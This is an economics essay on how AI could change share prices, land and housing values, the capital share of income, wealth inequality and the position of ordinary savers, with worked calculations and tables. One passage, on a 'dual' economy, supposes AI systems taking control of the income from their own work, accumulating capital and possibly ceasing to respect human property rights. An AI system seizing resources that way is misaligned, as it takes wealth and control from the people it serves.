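The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 gave economists a chance to see which firms investors expected to gain from AI. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, used a language model to judge which of 19,265 tasks that US workers do could be done more efficiently with ChatGPT's help. They then used millions of online career profiles to estimate how much of each listed firm's work consisted of such tasks. The estimate for IBM was among the highest.

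Over the next two weeks, shares in the most exposed fifth of firms gained 0.44% a day more than shares in the least exposed fifth, or almost 5% in total. The gap did not close afterwards. It also appeared among firms in the same industry and remained when the researchers left out technology companies, so enthusiasm for firms that sell AI doesn't fully explain it. The gains were larger at firms with a lot of their own data. This fits the earlier point about competition, since a rival can rent the same AI but can't easily copy a firm's customer records.

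Shareholders seem to have gained partly at workers' expense. After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell by 8% and hourly wages by 0.6% in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, compared with other occupations. The falls were larger where AI could do the core of the job, as with proofreaders, than where it could only help with side tasks. Exposed firms cut hiring for exposed jobs, and their profits rose more than those of other firms.

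In the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that shares in finance and transport fell overall after the release, and that in real estate the more exposed firms did worse than the less exposed ones. They suggest that investors may have expected new competitors to displace existing firms.

Schubert told a 2026 conference that the gap widened again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 (Atlanta Fed, *Research Spotlight 2*, 2026). He added that investors come to expect such releases, so later models should move prices less.

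These studies can't show whether faster growth would raise or lower the market as a whole, because they compare firms with one another. The gap between firms would be the same if all share prices had risen or fallen together. Two weeks is also a short period, during which the US published new inflation figures and its central bank raised its interest rate. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjust for movements in the whole market and several other common influences on share prices, which makes it less likely that this news explains the gap.

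Shares protect people against AI in Chen's model, but it is harder to say which real shares would do so. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures exposure by how a firm's weekly share returns move with unexpected changes in the use of AI. Among large US firms, AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, has the strongest positive link. The travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy are also positive. The average for high-technology firms is close to zero, and the chipmaker AMD and the cosmetics firm Estée Lauder are among the most negative. Estimates for single firms are noisy, and some of these rankings may be due to chance. Still, a worker who bought a technology fund in case AI took her job could not be sure that the fund would rise when she needed it.

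## What would happen to land, housing and natural resources?

When chips or robots earn unusually high profits, firms build more of them and the profits shrink. Nobody can add another plot beside Central Park or put more copper in the ground, so when more people want these things, their price rises. Land therefore looks like a safe thing to own in an AI boom, as long as people don't find ways to need less of it.

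Economists use the word "land" for everything useful that people can't produce, including mineral deposits and sunlight. Rent is the value of using land for a year. A house combines land with a building, and only the land is in fixed supply.

### How land's share of income could change

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily other inputs, such as machines and labour, can replace land. Suppose land starts with 5% of income, and the quantity of all other inputs grows 10-fold or 100-fold while the amount of land and the technology stay the same:

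| Elasticity of substitution | Land's share after 10-fold growth in other inputs | Land's share after 100-fold growth | Output after 100-fold growth | Total land rent after 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 34% | 84% | 17 times | 282 times |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 79 times | 79 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 1.6% | 0.5% | 91 times | 9.6 times |

Landowners end up with most of the income if land is hard to replace, because it becomes the bottleneck. If land is easy to replace, its share of income shrinks towards zero, but landowners still collect nearly ten times as much rent as before when the economy is 91 times as large.

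Landowners' share of income could not keep rising while the economy kept growing explosively. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines people build. At 30% growth, the economy would reach that limit in about eleven years. Growth could continue only if AI found ways to get more out of each hectare, which has the same effect as adding land.

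Fixed resources also hold the economy back in the middle case. Korinek and Suh rerun their "business as usual" scenario with a fixed resource whose owners always receive 10% of income. In the original scenario, wages keep rising because there are always some tasks machines can't do, but with the fixed resource they peak after about ten years. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so people add machines too slowly to keep up with automation. After about 25 years, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

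Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, argues that cheaper machine-made goods raise land rents only if people end up spending less on those goods in total. Suppose people spend a fixed total of 100 on everything except land, with 60 going to machine-made goods and 40 to other things, such as haircuts. They always spend as much on land as on those other things. If the price of machine-made goods halves and people buy 50% more of them, they spend 45 on them and 55 on other things, so land rents rise from 40 to 55. If they instead buy twice as many, rents stay at 40, and if they buy three times as many, rents fall to 10.

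Song's model holds total resources fixed, so it leaves out the income growth that a boom would bring. It still shows that cheaper goods don't necessarily leave people with more money for land. Customers, for example, have so far responded to cheaper AI computing by spending more on it.

### From rents to land prices

The price of a plot, like that of a share, is the present value of what it will pay. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, land that rents for 1 a year has these prices:

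| Growth of output | Growth of rents | Interest rate | Price of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 100 |
| 30% | 30% | 31% | 100 |
| 30% | 20% | 31% | 9 |
| 30% | 5% | 31% | 4 |

When rents grow as fast as output, faster growth doesn't change the price of land, just as with shares. In the last row, rents rise more than twice as fast as they do at 2% growth, yet the land loses 96% of its value. The price rises only if rents grow faster than output or jump at the start. If rents grew by 40% a year for ten years and then at the same rate as output, the land would be worth about 200.

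The economist Robin Hanson expects something like the second row. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicts that real-estate owners' wealth would grow about as fast as a machine-run economy, with interest rates similarly high. Anyone who held land during the boom would earn a good return, but the land would not be worth more on the day people learned that the boom was coming. With γ at 2, the news would hurt landowners as badly as shareholders, even if rents kept up with output.

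Chow and colleagues say land and commodities could "skyrocket" in value if AI can replace workers but not natural resources. They consider that condition highly uncertain, and say higher interest rates and the risk of extinction would push prices down. Land prices are therefore a poor guide to what investors expect of AI.

Land can also become worth more than the present value of its rents. In *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, Hirano and Toda (2024) show that this can happen when some parts of the economy grow faster than others, because savers use land to store wealth. They note that land-intensive industries have shrunk as a share of output and employment, yet real estate still makes up over half of household wealth in major countries.

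That might keep land expensive in an AI boom even if rents lagged. But someone who buys land for its resale value rather than its rent needs the price to rise as fast as the interest rate. In the example above, the interest rate is 31% a year, slightly higher than the economy's growth rate, so buyers would eventually run out of money. The overvaluation could last longer if interest rates stayed below the growth rate, as they do in some models where frightened workers do most of the lending.

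### Farmland

England's farmland shows how growth can first enrich landowners and then make them less important. Clark (2002, *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*) used records of charity-owned land to estimate competitive farm rents from 1500 to 1912. He found that income shifted rapidly from wages to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800. Later in the nineteenth century, wages rose relative to farm rents as industry expanded and Britain imported more of its food, contrary to David Ricardo's 1817 view that growth would always favour landlords because the supply of land was fixed.

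Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimate that English productivity growth rose from 3% a decade between 1600 and 1760 to 6% a decade between 1770 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to land's falling share of production. Doubling the number of workers and machines raises output by 41% if land receives half of all income, but by 87% if land receives a tenth.

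AI could continue that trend. Robots could tend each plant separately, researchers could breed crops with higher yields, and factories could make some foods using electricity instead of farmland. People who become ten times richer don't eat ten times as much. Farm rents would then grow much more slowly than economic output, and at an interest rate of 31% the price of an ordinary field could collapse even while its harvests improved.

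Farmland might keep its value if it had another use. If solar panels earn more per hectare than wheat, the rent depends on demand for electricity. But panels also work in deserts, so this would mostly help owners of sunny land near power lines or electricity users.

### Houses and city land

Growth doesn't always make homes more expensive. Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. The average price, adjusted for inflation, was not much higher in the 1960s than just before the First World War, even though incomes had risen a lot. Prices then climbed to about three times their 1900 level by 2012.

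Most of the rise in house prices between 1950 and 2012 came from land. Knoll and colleagues divide the price of a house into the cost of rebuilding it and the value of the plot. Assuming that land makes up half of the total, they attribute more than 80% of the rise to land. If land is only a quarter of the total, it still accounts for more than 70%.

The early figures are rough. Some cover only a small area, and houses have improved since 1870, when they lacked even electric lighting. But the broad pattern holds in most of the countries, with large differences between them. Real house prices rose by about 2% a year in Australia and Canada but only 0.4% in Germany, and in Japan they fell over the last two decades of the period. All these countries had access to similar technology, so planning rules, population and lending probably explain a good part of the differences.

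A likely reason for the long flat period is that trains, trams and cars kept bringing new land within reach of city jobs. AI could do this again through self-driving cars. If being able to work or sleep on the way made people willing to travel twice as far, four times as much land would be within reach of the centre. Robots could also make tall buildings cheaper, though this would make little difference where governments don't allow them. Where they do, a single owner who replaces five floors with twenty gains, but if everyone in the city does the same, rents per floor fall and the plot may end up worth less than before.

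Cheaper construction also lowers the value of existing buildings, since nobody will pay more for an old house than it costs to buy nearby land and build a similar one. Suppose a house is worth $500,000, split evenly between land and building. If robots cut the cost of building by 80%, the building's value falls to $50,000. The land would have to rise from $250,000 to $450,000 to keep the total price the same.

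AI can't make more places that are close to a particular park, have an unbroken view of the sea, or carry the city's most prestigious address. Demand for these could grow quickly if owners of capital became very rich. Workers could be worse off even if their wages bought as many manufactured goods as before, because richer people could outbid them for central homes. But if machines did all the office work, many people would no longer need to live near an office. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* suggests that a growing number of goods could stay in limited supply after full automation. The rich would then divide their spending between well-placed homes and other scarce luxuries.

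Halperin gave a similarly mixed answer about housing in his Mercatus Center interview. He expects mortgage rates to rise, but incomes might rise just as fast, so people could still afford their payments. Land could also become one of the few scarce things left, which would make homes more expensive. He was unsure of the net effect. Rents in ordinary neighbourhoods also depend on how many people share in the gains, because a tenant who loses her job to AI has no rising income to pay with.

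Hanson thinks the first human-level machines may be copies of human brains, some with bodies a few millimetres tall. Many billions could live in the space of one skyscraper, and they would pay "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". In his scenario the economy doubles every week to every month, which would make it very expensive to have goods in transit. A cargo that spends 30 days at sea costs its owner about 0.25% of its value in interest when the rate is 3% a year, and about 2.5% when the rate is 31%. If money doubled every month, the interest would equal the value of the cargo, and firms would pay a great deal to be near their customers. At 30% growth, they would have much less reason to crowd together.

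### Sites for data centres and power stations

A data centre takes up little land compared with a farm, and people can use it from far away. Its owner mainly needs electricity, so a plot with a ready grid connection can be worth far more than the field next to it. The extra value depends on how long others have to wait for a connection, regardless of what the land is worth as a farm. If a connection lets a data centre open three years early, its owner gains three years of profit, which is worth about two years' profit today when discounted at 31%.

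Most of the scarcity of electricity is temporary. Builders can add power lines, batteries and generators, or put a data centre beside a remote solar farm, and AI could speed up planning and construction. Until supply catches up, owners of existing power stations can charge high prices, and households on the same grid may pay more too. After that, the price of electricity should fall towards the cost of building and running new plants. Permits may be harder to get than equipment, because neighbours can block a power line even if robots could build it cheaply.

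Better technology can end the shortage without any construction. In Song's model, a fixed stock of computing equipment earns extra rent only while it limits how much computing people can use, so the rent disappears if each unit becomes so productive that people no longer need them all. A grid connection would likewise lose its premium if chips came to need much less power and demand for AI didn't grow to match.

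A high price for a field beside a substation is weak evidence of explosive growth. Buyers will pay more for such land to avoid the queue for a grid connection, and the price could be just as high if investors expected AI to become a large but ordinary industry. It may reflect delays in the local grid more than expectations about the world economy in 2040.

### Minerals

Robots, chips and power lines all contain metal. If the use of a metal grew by 30% a year along with output, deposits that would last 100 years at today's rate of use would be empty in less than 13 years. Even at 2% growth, they would last only 55 years. People have avoided running out in the past by finding new deposits and using less metal per product. AI could help them find more ore, mine poorer deposits, recycle old machines and design products that use cheaper materials in place of metals such as copper.

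Korinek and Suh expect microchips and chipmaking equipment to be the likely bottlenecks at first. Factories can produce more of both, but certain rare-earth minerals used in chips are in fixed supply. In the very long run, they suggest, the scarce resource may be matter or energy itself.

High interest rates would also encourage mine owners to extract metal sooner, unless they expected an extreme shortage. Suppose an owner can earn a profit of $5,000 on a tonne of metal today. At an interest rate of 3%, leaving the tonne in the ground for ten years is worthwhile only if the profit will then be more than about $6,700. At 31%, it would have to be more than $74,000. Mining sooner would lower prices now and leave less metal for later.

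New mines take years to open, so mineral prices could still jump if demand rose suddenly. Owners of working mines would profit, but owners of undeveloped deposits might not, because other mines and better recycling could bring prices back down before their own mines opened.

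## How much of national income would go to owners, and to which owners?

The capital share is the part of national income that people earn by owning things rather than by working. Landowners and mine owners receive only some of it. In rich countries it has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* in December 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They think full automation would push it towards 100%. A person's income would then depend almost entirely on how much capital they owned.

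### Why more capital has not meant a larger share

The capital share equals the amount of capital, measured in years of output, times what it earns before wear. Saving more raises the amount but lowers what each machine earns, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour determines which effect is larger. Suppose the number of machines grows tenfold while technology and the number of workers stay the same:

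| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share (33% at the start) | Total income of owners | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (machines need workers) | 5% | 0.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 (machines can replace workers) | 61% | 5.4 times | 1.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners have ten times as many machines and a fifth of the income. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of desert oases who dig so many wells that the desert becomes a swamp and nobody will pay for water. At an elasticity of 2, owners take most of the income, yet wages rise by about 70%, so workers can be better off even with a smaller share of income.

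Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour in the US. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour rather than machines, which suggests labour is the scarcer of the two.

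### Piketty's argument and Rognlie's reply

The economist Thomas Piketty disagreed in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. He argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated when the return on capital, r, is higher than the economy's growth rate, g. If r is 5% and g is 2%, the wealth of an heir who reinvests everything grows three percentage points a year faster than the economy. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, adds that this gap can't explain very large concentrations of wealth unless the rich also save a larger share of their income or earn higher returns than other people.

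He also argued that capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates, which requires an elasticity above one. His evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that their capital shares were lower then too. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* defends him, arguing that the rate of profit stayed near 5% while the amount of capital varied widely, and that few of his critics explain why. If the return stays at 5%, a rise in capital from three to six years of output doubles the capital share from 15% to 30%.

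Matthew Rognlie replied in 2014 that these figures mix several things. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions in both countries once he subtracted depreciation, adjusted for changes in the price of capital goods and excluded housing.

Statisticians count the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes as capital income. When house prices and rents rise in London, the value of capital and the income from it both rise, even though no machine has replaced a worker. Housing can therefore keep the measured return steady while capital grows relative to output, which answers at least part of the challenge from Piketty's defenders.

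Depreciation matters because money that only replaces worn-out machines doesn't make anyone richer. Suppose output is 100 and owners receive 40, of which 15 goes on replacements. Their gross share is 40%. Subtracting the 15 from both their income and output gives a net share of 25 out of 85, or 29%. *Is labour's share of income really declining?* (Bunker, 2015) describes three studies that questioned the reported fall in labour's share, including one by Benjamin Bridgman of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

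The distinction between gross and net shares would matter more in an AI boom. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. If owners' gross income rose to 55 but replacing capital took 30 of that, their gross share would rise by 15 percentage points, but their net share would rise by only about six.

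### How full automation could concentrate income

Trammell and Patel agree with Piketty's critics that capital accumulation has limited itself in the past, because adding capital lowered its return. But they think AI will eventually provide a good machine-made substitute for every product. The return will then stay high as owners add machines, as in the AK model, and owners' income will eventually far exceed total wages, even if people still work and earn more than today.

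The distribution of income would then come to match the distribution of capital, which is much more unequal than that of income today. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

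The kind of capital people own matters too. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Shareholders have a better claim on the gains, but share ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient that Trammell and Patel put above 0.9. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

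If the rich also saved more or earned more on their wealth, inequality would keep growing. Trammell and Patel give two pieces of evidence on returns. First, Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Second, private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors mostly can't buy shares in such companies while they are growing fastest.

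The evidence on private companies is weaker than the evidence on endowments. A larger private sector doesn't show that its investors earn more after adjusting for risk, since many young companies fail. Small savers can also own part of a private firm indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI. AI might narrow the gap by making it cheaper to value unusual companies or pool small savings, though Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close completely.

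Small differences in returns compound into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and reinvest everything they earn. After 30 years, the family that earns 5% a year has $4.3 million and the family that earns 7% has $7.6 million, or 76% more. At returns of 27% and 29%, they would have $1.3 billion and $2.1 billion, and the second family would be 60% richer. The same two-point advantage therefore produces a slightly smaller relative gap when all returns are high.

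High returns make a much bigger difference if the advantage grows with the return, or if the families save at different rates:

| Advantage of the richer family | Its wealth relative to the other's after 30 years: ordinary return of 5% | The same: ordinary return of 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Earns two points more | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Earns 1.4 times the ordinary return | 1.8 times | 12 times |
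| Earns the same but reinvests 90% of its income instead of 60% | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |

Saving habits could therefore matter more than access to private markets. Today, a family that spends its fortune can recover by working. In a fully automated economy it might never recover, and Trammell and Patel expect rich families to use trusts that stop their heirs from spending too much. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. They have done so by adopting machines and methods that make their workers more productive, which would no longer help once output didn't depend on workers.

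### Would the capital share really reach 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but thinks Trammell and Patel jump too quickly to the extreme case, in which workers' share falls to zero. That can happen if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything. Otherwise, it requires capital to keep growing without limit, and savers will keep adding machines only if the return never falls below what they require. The capital share could instead stop rising at 60% or 70%. Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion in another reply.

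A calculation shows how much depends on the details. Take an economy where capital earns 11% before wear and 5% after it, and where the elasticity is 2. Suppose AI makes machines more productive, and savers add more machines until the return after wear is back at 5%. The capital share ends up as follows:

| Productivity of machines | Wear of 6% a year | Wear of 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 33% | 22% |
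| Twice as high | 67% | 43% |
| Three times as high | Approaches 100% | 65% |

With depreciation at 6%, capital accumulates without limit if machines become three times as productive, but not if they become only twice as productive. Doubling their productivity doubles wages, even though it halves workers' share of income.

Albrecht considers depreciation a serious obstacle, because the progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, a machine has to earn 33% of its value a year, however many machines there already are.

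But when chips lose value through obsolescence rather than wear, the same savings buy more computing power every year, while steady progress raises the return that new chips must earn only one time. As long as machines can easily replace workers, the yearly gains eventually outweigh the higher required return. If progress stops, so does this kind of depreciation. Obsolescence is therefore a better reason to expect the capital share to rise slowly than to expect it to stop rising. Scarce land and energy, or essential tasks that only people can do, are more likely to stop the rise.

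### Larger fortunes before full automation

Wealth could become more concentrated long before machines can do all work. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), automation makes firms want more capital, which people supply only for a higher return. Owners of capital therefore keep part of the gain from automation permanently, and wages can stagnate even as output grows. The higher return also lets existing fortunes grow faster until something breaks them up.

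A simplified example shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose fortunes grow by 1% a year relative to the wealth of a family just starting out, and each year 3% of families lose their fortune and return to that starting level. In the long run, about 0.1% of families have more than ten times the starting level. If fortunes grow by 2% a year instead, about 3% of families are that rich.

At those rates, a fortune takes more than a century to grow tenfold relative to a newcomer's wealth. If the gap in growth rates were ten percentage points a year, it would take about 24 years. A modest rise in returns would therefore change the distribution of wealth slowly, but the returns in some models of full automation could change it within a generation.

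### Chips, software and AI systems as owners

Which owners gain also depends on what is scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, divide production among human thinking, AI software and physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software almost for free, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. Their long-run predictions are:

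| Scenario | Workers' share | AI software's share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool for people | Stays well above zero | Falls to zero | Settles below 100% |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Stays well above zero | Rises, then falls to zero | Settles below 100% |
| AI does all essential tasks | Falls to zero | May rise sharply, then falls to zero | Approaches 100% |

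The prediction about software assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a company with the only good AI model could charge far more. In a November 2026 speech, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that if a few developers dominated the industry, much of the return could go to their owners and labour's share could fall. He also thought competition had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026), a news agency's report of the speech.

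In all these scenarios people own the capital. Growiec and colleagues also consider a "dual" economy in which AI systems control the income from their own work. Companies might give them this control to compete better, or the systems might take it. The AI systems then buy chips and robots, and their share of all capital grows. If they started with 1% of all capital and their holdings grew by 30% a year while people's grew by 5%, they would own half after about 22 years.

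Inequality among people could fall in this case, because the human economy would stagnate with its existing mix of wages and capital. Measures of human inequality would then make the outcome look better than it is. Whether foreigners or AI systems own the machines makes no difference to people who receive none of the income. The dual economy also depends on AI systems respecting human property rights, and if they stopped, owning shares would no longer protect anyone.

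### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would slow growth. They also accept that countries would need to agree on it, because investors can put new investment wherever taxes are lower. If someone has equal investments in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a 5% return, or less than two years at 27%.

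Albrecht argues that such a tax would hurt workers in the years before full automation, even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means capital must earn 10% before tax, so people build fewer machines until it does. In the starting economy above, but with an elasticity of 1, the stock of machines shrinks by 43% and wages fall by 17%. Wages fall by 11% of the original output and the government collects only 9%, so workers end up worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

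This result assumes that savers won't accept any lower return, and it describes the economy after many years. It also weakens as wages become a smaller share of income. In a fully automated economy with a 27% return, a 50% tax would lower the growth rate from 26% to 12.5% (with impatience at 1% and γ at 1). After ten years, the economy would be about three times its original size rather than ten times. People who owned no capital could still prefer the tax, because without it they would receive almost nothing.

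Other taxes may do less damage. Trammell later added to the essay that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would leave ownership of capital concentrated. Heavier taxes on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than other capital taxes, since about half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. A land tax doesn't discourage production, but it can't raise more than landowners receive from their land.

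Growiec and colleagues prefer "universal basic capital", which would give everybody a non-sellable claim on capital income. If people could sell their claims, ownership would become concentrated again. A tax on the use of AI models would help least in the long run, because in their framework software's share of income shrinks to zero. They don't account for how people would change their saving in response to each policy, so their ranking gives the direction of each policy's effect but not its size.

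Piketty is more hopeful about politics than the essay that borrows his argument. He thinks political choices determine most inequality, and that societies have become more equal since the late eighteenth century. In 2024, Brazil proposed a minimum tax on billionaires to the G20. The G20 didn't adopt it, and the US strongly opposed it, but Piketty expects some countries to introduce such a tax eventually.

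### What the US figures show so far

US workers received 53.0% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The remaining 47% is gross, so part of it only replaces worn-out capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first reported 52.8% for the second quarter but later revised its data from 2021 onward, so the change from 52.8% to 53.0% doesn't indicate a recovery.

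Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened before modern AI. The share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a peak of 66.2% in 1960 and mostly 54–57% since 2010. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

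Productivity growth isn't yet evidence of an AI effect either. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains began before AI could have caused them. Barr also said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. AI may have contributed a little to the latest fall in workers' share, but we can't use these figures to separate its effect from a decline that was already under way.

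AI has had a clearer effect on wealth, through share prices. Shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), which attributes the rise in share prices to AI. The richest 0.1% of households held $13.3 trillion of shares and investment funds in early 2026, 18% more than a year earlier (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

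Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned about 1%. The stock market rally has hardly changed the poorer half's share, which was 1.1% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

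## Would people with modest savings gain or lose?

A worker who earns $60,000 a year and has $50,000 in savings would have to live on what those savings earn if AI took her job and nothing replaced her wage. At a real return of 5%, she would need $1.2 million to draw $60,000 a year without spending the principal. At 27%, the return on machines in the fully automated economy described earlier, she would need about $222,000. Her $50,000 would earn $13,500 in the first year, which is more than five times what it would earn at 5% but less than a quarter of her old wage.

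If the return on savings rises from 5% to 27%, a worker with $50,000 in savings and a $60,000 wage earns an extra $11,000 a year from her savings, enough to make up for an 18% pay cut. Someone on the same wage with $273,000 in savings could lose the whole wage and be no worse off.

### When the wage stops

She does much better if she keeps her job for a few years after returns rise. The table assumes that she reinvests everything her savings earn until the wage stops:

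| Years the wage lasts after returns reach 27% | Savings if she adds nothing | What they earn in a year | Savings if she adds $10,000 a year | What they earn in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $13,500 | $50,000 | $13,500 |
| 3 | $102,000 | $27,700 | $141,000 | $38,100 |
| 5 | $165,000 | $44,600 | $251,000 | $67,600 |
| 10 | $546,000 | $147,000 | $913,000 | $247,000 |

Without adding anything, she can replace her wage after a little over six years. At a 5% return, that would take 65 years.

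Small differences in spending can also determine whether her savings grow or run out. If her wage stops immediately and she lives on $10,000 a year, her savings keep growing, and after about eleven years they earn $60,000 a year. If she spends $15,000 a year, they run out in the tenth year. If she loses her job before returns rise, she may have nothing left to invest by the time they do. For example, spending $25,000 a year at a 5% return would leave her with less than $4,000 after two years.

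Wages might also rise. In the earlier example, where the number of machines grows tenfold and the elasticity of substitution is 2, wages rise by about 70%. Income per machine falls by 46%, leaving no return after wear. This worker would gain $42,000 a year in wages and lose $2,500 in investment income. She would be far better off in that economy than in one with a 27% return and no wage, while someone who lives on $1 million of investments would prefer the second.

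Researchers disagree about which way wages would move first. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* suggests that technical progress could keep wages stable or raise them for a while, before scarce land and energy push them below subsistence in the long run. In the IMF working paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but that "can easily take generations". People would have time to save from their wages if the fall came later, but would already need savings if it came first.

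### Bonds, deposits, shares, houses and pensions

Long-term bonds with fixed payments would be the worst asset to own. Suppose the worker put her $50,000 into a 30-year government bond that yields 2% and pays everything at the end. If yields then jump to 10%, she can sell it for only about $5,200, a loss of about 90%. A similar ten-year bond would sell for about $23,500. She can hold the 30-year bond to the end and collect the promised $90,600, but after the jump a new saver could buy the same payout for $5,200. TIPS would protect her against inflation, but not against a rise in real rates.

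If growth raises the safe rate, bank deposits do well, because they keep their face value and earn the higher rate as soon as the bank passes it on. But in Maresca's 2026 model, frightened workers push the safe rate to near zero, so a depositor would earn almost nothing while shareholders earned over 20%.

Trammell and Patel expect index fund dividends to rise even if share prices fall, and they consider dividends the more relevant measure. That is right for someone who can wait, but a worker who has just lost her job may have to sell. If she held $50,000 of shares and γ were 2, news of 30% growth would cut their value to less than $5,000. Her dividends would start at about $1,500 a year and take more than twelve years to reach $60,000. If γ were 1, the share price would not fall, so she could sell some shares without a loss.

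A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage has an asset that may rise or fall in value and a debt that becomes less of a burden when interest rates rise. A 30-year mortgage of $300,000 at a fixed 6% costs about $21,800 a year. If the rate on new mortgages later rose to 12%, a new borrower would pay $37,200 a year for the same loan, and the remaining payments on the old one would be worth $176,000 at the new rate. *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) suggests that long-term fixed-rate debt could benefit borrowers in an AI boom.

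But the borrower has to keep making the payments. If she loses her wage, her $50,000 covers them for a little over two years, or less if she also uses it to buy food. A borrower with a variable-rate mortgage doesn't get the benefit.

A typical home may not rise in value with the boom. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a typical home's value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people. Owners would at least have somewhere to live if rents rose.

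A defined-benefit pension pays a set income based on salary and years of service. If the pension rises with prices, a retired teacher can buy as much as before however high interest rates go, though she doesn't share in economic growth. Someone who takes the pension as a lump sum is more exposed to interest rates, because higher rates reduce the lump sum. An income of $30,000 a year for twenty years is worth about $490,000 at an interest rate of 2%, and $255,000 at 10%. A younger worker who loses her job also stops earning pension rights.

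People with variable-rate debts lose when rates rise. An increase of 22 percentage points adds $2,200 a year to the interest on a $10,000 credit card balance. People with no assets or debts depend entirely on wages, their families and the government.

### Why high returns might not reach small savers

A return of 27% in a growth model is an average over all capital, before costs and taxes. If the worker can get it only through a fund that charges 2% a year plus a fifth of the profits, she is left with 20%. If she then pays a quarter of her gains in tax each year, she keeps 15%. At that rate, her $50,000 grows to $202,000 in ten years instead of $546,000, and she would need $400,000 to replace her wage.

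Some costs are the same for everyone, which favours large investors. Spending $5,000 on an expert's opinion of a company uses up a tenth of the savings of someone with $50,000, but hardly matters to someone with $50 million. Trammell and Patel think this is one reason fast-growing firms stay private. The value of such firms lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, so small investors, who can't afford to investigate, will pay less for a share than large investors will.

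They also doubt that firms will want small investors' money in the future. Companies go public to reach more savers, but if a few people owned almost everything, going public would raise little extra money. Governments could counter this by making it easier for firms to go public, or by letting some banks invest deposits more freely. Giving banks that freedom would probably require stronger deposit insurance, which would leave taxpayers with more of the risk.

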